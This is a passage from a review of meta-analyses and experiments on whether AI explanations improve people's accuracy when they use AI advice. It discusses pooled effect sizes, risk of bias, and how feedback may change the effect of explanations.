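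Showing people the fullest display instead of the combined verdict alone raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%. They accepted right advice 9.6 percentage points more often, but also rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. Overall accuracy rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Even with the fullest display, people scored eight points lower than they would have by accepting every verdict.

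### The pooled evidence

Three meta-analyses have combined many experiments of this kind. They express results in standard deviations, which makes experiments with different tasks comparable. An effect of 0.09 means the average score rose by 0.09 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If that spread is about ten percentage points, the gain is less than one point.

Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 review covers nine articles, and Haag included three times as many. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers AI assistance more broadly and combines 370 results from 106 experiments.

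| Review | Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice and a bare prediction | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice and people alone | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | Explained advice and AI advice without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Haag | Explained advice and people alone | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
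| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI and the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI and people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

All three found that people with AI help outperform people working alone by more than half a standard deviation. Very little of this improvement seems to come from explanations. Haag's estimate of 0.09 is statistically significant, but it relies partly on experiments with a high risk of bias, which had an average effect of 0.28. Experiments with a low risk had an average effect of 0.05, which could be due to chance. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

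The reviews treat confidence scores in opposite ways. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation, so two of their 11 comparisons with a bare prediction test confidence scores. For the same reason, they had to leave the study by Bansal and colleagues out of that comparison. Haag counts a prediction with a confidence score as AI advice without an explanation, just like a bare prediction. These choices probably matter little because every effect is so small, but neither estimate isolates what an explanation adds to a bare prediction.

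Each review also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. Schemmer and colleagues compared types of data and found that explained advice improved on people alone by 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables of figures. Because the people alone had no AI, the gap between text and tables may reflect how useful the predictions were. Bansal and colleagues' experiment also supplied 14 of the 23 results for text. Haag found that effects varied with the risk of bias but not with the type of explanation.

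Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, with and without confidence scores, or with different types of participant. The results depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination scored 0.46 above people alone, and when the AI did better, it scored 0.54 below the AI alone. In one team's experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

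Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would give some support to the expertise condition. But the pattern could arise even if everyone were equally good at judging this, because overruling the AI is more often a mistake when the AI is usually right. The pattern also concerns AI advice in general, with or without explanations.

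None of the reviews can test the three-part claim. Vaccaro and colleagues came closest to coding expertise by analysing participant type, which separates groups such as doctors, students and crowd workers but does not measure what they knew about the task. Haag used cognitive fit theory to interpret the results but did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task. The closest thing to a pooled test of task fit is Fok and Weld's classification of 29 results by whether the explanation allowed verification. None of the reviews coded faithfulness. Haag wanted to examine the validity of explanations and users' knowledge of AI, but too few experiments had reported them.

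Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations and confidence scores. This goes further than their evidence, which shows only that the explanations researchers happened to test made no difference on average. Some kinds of explanation could still help a good deal.

### What an average near zero can hide

Suppose that 20 experiments compare advice with and without an explanation. In four of them, the explanation lets knowledgeable users check the answer, and the effect is 0.60. In the other 16, the explanation does slight harm, with an effect of −0.04. The average is (4 × 0.60 − 16 × 0.04) / 20, or about 0.09, the same as Haag's estimate. The right conclusion would be to use the kind of explanation that worked in the four experiments and drop the others, but a reader who saw only the average would conclude that explanations hardly matter.

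About half of the variation between results in Haag's data was more than chance would produce. When Haag removed the five most extreme results, that share fell to 15%, while the average effect stayed at 0.10. So explanations seem to have had similarly small effects in most experiments and unusually large ones in a few. Explanations may help a lot under some conditions, but researchers seem to have rarely created those conditions.

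Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations made no significant difference on visual puzzles but raised accuracy by 24 points on logic questions, so an average of the two results would describe neither task. An average can also hide opposite effects within one experiment. Bansal and colleagues' participants gained about as much from explanations of right answers as they lost from explanations of wrong ones. Pooling accuracy scores from more experiments can't separate these effects, because each score already combines the gains and losses.

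Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the average effect of explanations in Vaccaro and colleagues' data may hide two opposite results. They recorded whether each experiment gave participants feedback, meaning the right answers as they went along. In the 148 results with explanations but no feedback, people with AI did worse than the better of the human or AI alone, by 0.31. In the 24 with both, they did better by 0.30, although the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). A simple average of all 172 results would be about −0.22. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference.

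Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This fits the idea that people can get some of the knowledge they need to use explanations from earlier cases. But none of the experiments varied feedback, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' experiment meets the criteria for Vaccaro and colleagues' review, and its 11 groups with explanations all received feedback. If the review included them, they make up nearly half of the 24 results. Those groups beat both the AI and people alone, but so did the people who saw only a prediction and a confidence score.

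Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Participants may have needed more than twenty decisions to learn from the feedback, or there may be little to learn when the outcome is as uncertain as a student's grade. An experiment that varied feedback and explanations independently could show whether feedback makes explanations useful. It would need tasks where participants soon find out whether they were right, which doctors and judges often cannot do.
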